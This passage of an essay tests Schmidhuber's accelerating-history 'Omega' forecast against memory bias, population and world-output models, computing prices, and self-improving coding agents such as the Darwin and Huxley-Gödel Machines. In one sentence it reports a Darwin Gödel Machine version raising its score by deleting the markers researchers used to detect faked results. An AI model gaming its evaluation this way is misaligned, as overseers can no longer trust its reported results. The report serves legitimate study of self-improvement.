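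This close fit does not count against memory, because the equal-memory rule gives the same curve, a constant divided by the distance to an end date, with the observer's present as that date. A close fit over ten billion years does not show whether the end date is 2029 or, say, 2006, because before about 1800 the two dates give intervals that differ by less than 10 percent. After that the evidence is mixed. Modis has 45 years between his milestones of 1950 and 1995. Korotayev's formula gives 38 years for that interval if the end date is 2029 and 27 if it is 2006, so 2029 fits better. For the 50 years from 1900 to 1950, it gives 63 and 52 years, so 2006 fits better.

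The shape of the curve does rule out one combination of real acceleration and memory loss. If real events became more frequent in proportion to 1/distance, and memory also thinned them out in proportion to 1/age, the two effects would multiply and the curve would fall with roughly the square of the distance. The exponent would then be about 2, but Korotayev found 1.003. On this simple model, the more of the pattern memory explains, the less real acceleration can explain.

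Pooling lists does not remove a bias they share. Averaging dates from fifteen compilers reduces independent errors of 10 percent to about 2.6 percent, but if all fifteen remember the past in proportion to 1/age, the average keeps that bias. Liu's twelve samples show that people in very different countries can agree and still share a strong preference for recent events. Modis and Panov read different books, but both compiled their lists around 2000 and relied on modern authors. Human memory cannot have thinned out the Cambrian record, but old rocks are scarcer than young ones, and the compilers follow our own branch of life more closely as they approach the present. On Modis's list, 19 of the 27 milestones date from the first hominids or later.

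Lists from different periods would be a better check. The dates so far are:

| List | Compiled | Converges on | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Modis, fitted by Korotayev | about 2000 | 2029 | 29 |
| Panov's own calculation | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Panov, fitted by Korotayev | 2003 | 2027 | 24 |
| Schmidhuber | 2003 | 2040 | 37 |

Slides by Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, list Panov's own date as 2004. That is a year after he first presented the work, almost exactly what a pure memory effect would produce. The same list gives 2027 with Korotayev's method, so the choice of method alone moves the end by 23 years. We can't use the four modern results to distinguish a memory effect from a real date in the 2020s or 2030s, because their compilers all lived at the same time. Adams lived earlier, and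 his main date was a century too early to match any of theirs. This favours the memory explanation, but only weakly, because it rests on one essay with an unusual formula.

The people who built these lists do not agree that a singularity is coming either. Korotayev expects no explosion of technology near 2029 and thinks development is more likely to begin slowing then. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, Modis treated all milestones as equally important and calculated the complexity each one added from the time until the next. The totals could be the start of a rise towards a singularity, but Modis prefers to read them as the first half of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off.

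Modis's forecasts have shifted too. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 work, he notes that an exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and expected the next around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and moved the next one to about 2050–2052. In 2002 he thought change was about to stop accelerating, and Modis (2026) still suggests that the slowdown may begin soon, so his turning point, like the convergence dates, has stayed close to the time of writing.

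### The doubt in later versions

In 2003 Schmidhuber warned only of wishful thinking. In 2006 he raised the memory problem in the abstract of the long paper and discussed it at the end. In the companion paper for the anniversary meeting, he repeated the remark about his birth year and the equal-memory rule, but left out the historians of 1525 and the 1/*n* rule and referred readers to the long paper. He updated the argument in a 2012 chapter, and in its abstract he still asked whether the pattern is a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events.

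Schmidhuber leaves the question out of his TEDx talk of the same year. In the 2022 *Annotated History*, he says that the events are the most important "from a human perspective" and advises taking the forecast with a grain of salt. He refers to the 2006 text for this advice but doesn't explain the reason for it. Readers learn that the pattern now goes back to the Big Bang, but they have to follow the reference to learn that Schmidhuber once suspected it was an illusion.

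## Two tests that do not rely on remembered history

If history really sped up, population and economic output should show it, at least where the figures are good. Unlike a list of great events, the number of people alive in 1750 does not depend on what an author remembers. Schmidhuber's own forecasts allow a second test, because most of the dates he gave for them in 2003 and 2006 have now passed.

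### Population and the doomsday of November 2026

In exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the size of the population. The simplest version is

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

where *N* is the population, *t* the year and *C* a constant. When the population doubles, the number of people added each year quadruples. The solution is

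*N* = *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*),

which becomes infinite in the year *t*ₛ. Each doubling takes half of the time left. With 400 years to go, the next doubling takes 200 years and the one after that takes 100. These are Schmidhuber's halving intervals, so on a hyperbolic curve ending in 2040 the population would double between each entry on his list and the next.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that crowding slows growth in most species but that people might differ. People communicate and can join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula *N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99, where *N* is the population and τ is the number of years left until the formula makes it infinite. The typical error was about 7 percent. The fitted end date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5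 years, which they converted to Friday, 13 November 2026. That was von Foerster's birthday, and the title was partly a joke.

Here is what their formula gives for later years, next to modern estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

For thirty years the real population stayed slightly above the formula's prediction, then fell far below it. On the formula's doomsday date, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the peak of population growth at 2.1 percent a year, around 1970. The growth rate is now below 1 percent.

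Schmidhuber's entry for 1960 includes the peak of the population explosion, and that date is about right. But a hyperbolic curve has no peak before its end date, so population growth, the easiest development on his list to measure, stopped following the pattern about one lifetime before Omega.

### Does the end date move?

If memory creates the pattern, the end date should always lie shortly after the observer's time. Von Foerster and colleagues believed that their doomsday date did not move with the observer. They wrote that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, but they did not show the calculation.

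Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted newer data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and got a different result. Until about 3000 BC, the population grew roughly exponentially, taking about 3,000 years to triple. It then accelerated slowly, on a curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and only the data from 1700 to 2000 give a date of 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

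So someone in 1700, even with modern estimates of the past, would have put the end eleven centuries later than Yakovenko does. The speed-up of the last three centuries is real, but this result counts against one steady acceleration since the Stone Age. It also looks nothing like a memory effect, which would have put the end soon after 1700.

The best independent support for 2040 comes from Johansen and Sornette. They tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000 and let the exponent of the curve vary. According to Yakovenko, the exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A simple hyperbola has an exponent of 1, so the 2040 curve is almost exactly hyperbolic, but Yakovenko considers the other two close enough to count as well.

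The pattern then failed for all three after 2000, when population growth slowed. Yakovenko can fit the slowdown only with the 2030 date, and only by replacing the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people. That peak looks doubtful, because the United Nations estimates that the population has already passed it and expects growth to continue into the 2080s.

### World output

Population may be the wrong measure, since richer societies now turn their gains into higher incomes instead of more children. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) therefore used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

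In a later reply to a critic, Roodman gave the core of his model as

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, it follows the simple hyperbola. Any value above 0 leads to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's estimate is about 0.55. At that value, output grows about 3.5-fold each time the distance to the end date halves.

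Roodman added randomness to the model at every moment, so that a shock such as the Black Death affects everything after it. He had hoped this would make the explosion merely possible. But when he simulated 10,000 futures from 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is not a real-world probability, because it depends on the equation being right and staying right.

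Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data before a given year and compared the next figure with the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the economy grew faster in the 19th century than earlier history implied. All four figures since 1990 were low. A smooth curve with his exponent and an end date of 2047 implies that the world economy would grow by about 6.5 percent in 2019 and almost 9 percent in 2026, but the actual rate is around 3 percent.

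Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which also does not fit steady acceleration. Growth theory attributes this to a weakened feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, but then families in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI that can replace human workers might restore the loop, because an economy can build more computers whenever it has the money.

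Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and may spike, plunge or do both. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median date of 2047, and contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

### Guesses about the ancient world

Much of the early data consists of estimates like Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, which multiplies an estimated population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced one influential set of population estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

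In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But he argued that throwing them out mostly leaves us ignorant and does not make sudden jumps more likely. Growth since 1500, where the data are best, looks more like continuous acceleration than a few periods of steady growth. Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, though he found it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes and that these may be over.

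Hanson (1998) had already developed the episodic view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In his 2000 revision, the best hyperbola missed the data by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004. A curve with three periods of exponential growth, joined by gradual or sharp transitions, missed by 1.7 percent. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is heading for a doubling time of about 6 years. Some of the improvement in fit is expected, since Hanson's curve has more adjustable parameters.

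Hanson's model has no built-in end date. After another jump of similar size, output might double every week or two, but his estimates of when the present period ends range from 1963 to 2162. Roodman pointed out that a faster period could bring on a still faster one within days, so this model could also lead to a singularity.

These series support Schmidhuber in one respect, because they show that growth accelerated enormously regardless of what people remember about it. They give little support to a single pattern running through 40,000 years, and the fitted curves end at dates ranging from 2004 to 2047. Roodman's range of 2031 to 2063 includes 2040 but doesn't single it out. A curve for output also can't show when the next great invention will arrive.

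### The revolution due in 2015

In 2003 Schmidhuber expected a radical change by 2015, driven by universal learning algorithms and by a search for programs like the one his Gödel machine performs. With the usual margin of 10 percent of the distance to Omega, a change between mid-2012 and mid-2017 would fit his prediction. That period included several advances in AI. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

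The timing fits AI research reasonably well. Outside the field, most people noticed a revolution only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That was far too late to match 2015 and slightly too late to match the entry Schmidhuber dates to 2020.

Schmidhuber was wrong about the method. These systems learn by making many small adjustments to the connections in large neural networks, not by searching for proofs or running a provably near-optimal search through possible programs. AlexNet was a feedforward network, in which signals pass through once without loops. In 2003 he had contrasted the methods he expected with the "limited space of reactive mappings" that such networks offer. He came closer in his 2006 paper, where he also bet on LSTM, which Google was using for speech recognition by 2015.

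### Brains and the price of computing

In his 2003 forecast, Schmidhuber also predicted that the fastest computers would match the brain's raw computing power by 2015. In 2006 he estimated that the supercomputers of the day had roughly 1 percent of that power. The fastest, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed about 280 trillion calculations per second, so matching a brain would take about 28 quadrillion. China's Tianhe-2 led the world ranking in 2015 with 34 quadrillion, so the forecast was correct by his own estimate.

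The forecast that many computers would have substantially more power than a brain by about 2020 is harder to score, because estimates of the brain's power differ so much that the result can depend on which one is used. Only eight machines in the public ranking of November 2020 exceeded 28 quadrillion calculations per second. But Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 1 quadrillion is enough. In 2020, a server with a few good graphics chips could reach that speed, and a great many such servers existed.

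The price forecast is easier to check. Schmidhuber expected computers to keep getting about 1,000 times faster per euro every decade, which means doubling every year. Moravec had found that pace in the 1990s. Schmidhuber attributed it to Moore's law, but that law's doubling every two years gives a factor of only 32 per decade.

Progress since then has been slower still. In November 2006 Nvidia's best graphics card cost $599 and performed about 346 billion calculations per second. Its RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion of the same kind. That is 91 times as many per dollar after 18 years, or about 12 times per decade. At Schmidhuber's rate, the gain would have been nearly 300,000 times. AI programs can often use less precise arithmetic, which raises the actual gain to roughly 55 times per decade. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Marius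 Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics chips, or grew 17 times per decade.

This matters for Omega because Schmidhuber expected single machines to approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040, provided Moore's law held. By his estimate of a brain's power, that takes about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. El Capitan, the fastest machine in the November 2025 ranking, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Since 2006, the top machine has become about 100 times faster per decade, partly because governments have paid for bigger ones. At that pace, a single machine would match all human brains in the mid-2060s.

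### Self-improvement by testing

Schmidhuber asked whether practical Gödel machines would set off runaway self-improvement in 2030, but did not forecast that they would. In 2006 he noted that no practical version existed. Two systems from 2025 are named after the Gödel machine, but neither meets the definition.

Before a true Gödel machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching to the new program now is better than continuing to search for another, which is harder than proving that the rewrite helps. If the machine's axioms correctly describe its hardware and surroundings, the proof guarantees that no alternative was worth waiting for.

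The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the changed version attempts programming tasks. The system keeps working versions in an archive and chooses versions from it to modify in the next round. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14 to 31 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all of the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files.

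Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. They noticed that the agents with the best scores do not always produce the best descendants, so their system judges an agent by how all its descendants perform. It scored slightly higher than the Darwin version, using less than half the computing time on one benchmark and about a seventh on another. They also showed that, under certain assumptions, a system with perfect knowledge of an agent's long-run potential could act as a Gödel machine does. In practice, their system has to estimate that potential from a limited number of tests.

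A test result is much weaker than a proof. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small gain may be due to chance. The test can also measure the wrong thing. One version of the Darwin system scored well by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect faked results. But tests are much more practical, because nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a new coding agent will be more useful to its users.

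### Fast progress in 2026

AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led.

Mathematics has moved even faster. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Machines this good at proofs remove one obstacle to a Gödel machine,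 but it is still difficult to state what to prove.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

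The reports from the two companies are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Runaway self-improvement would require AI to do a much larger share, and Anthropic's figure rose quickly enough in six months that such a share by 2030 is quite possible.

If that happens, Schmidhuber's date will look accurate, but others reached similar dates without his pattern. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2023, and since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Both argued from the causes of machine intelligence, above all faster hardware. Much of the progress came because companies spent far more on computing than before, which made up for its price falling less than hoped. None of Schmidhuber's lists includes this increase in spending.

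If the halving in the long list continues, separate revolutions, each comparable to the spread of the Web, should come around 2030, 2035 and mid-2037. A general AI boom would not be enough to support the halving. One enormous change in 2028, followed by a decade of adjustment, would prove many AI forecasters right but break the pattern.
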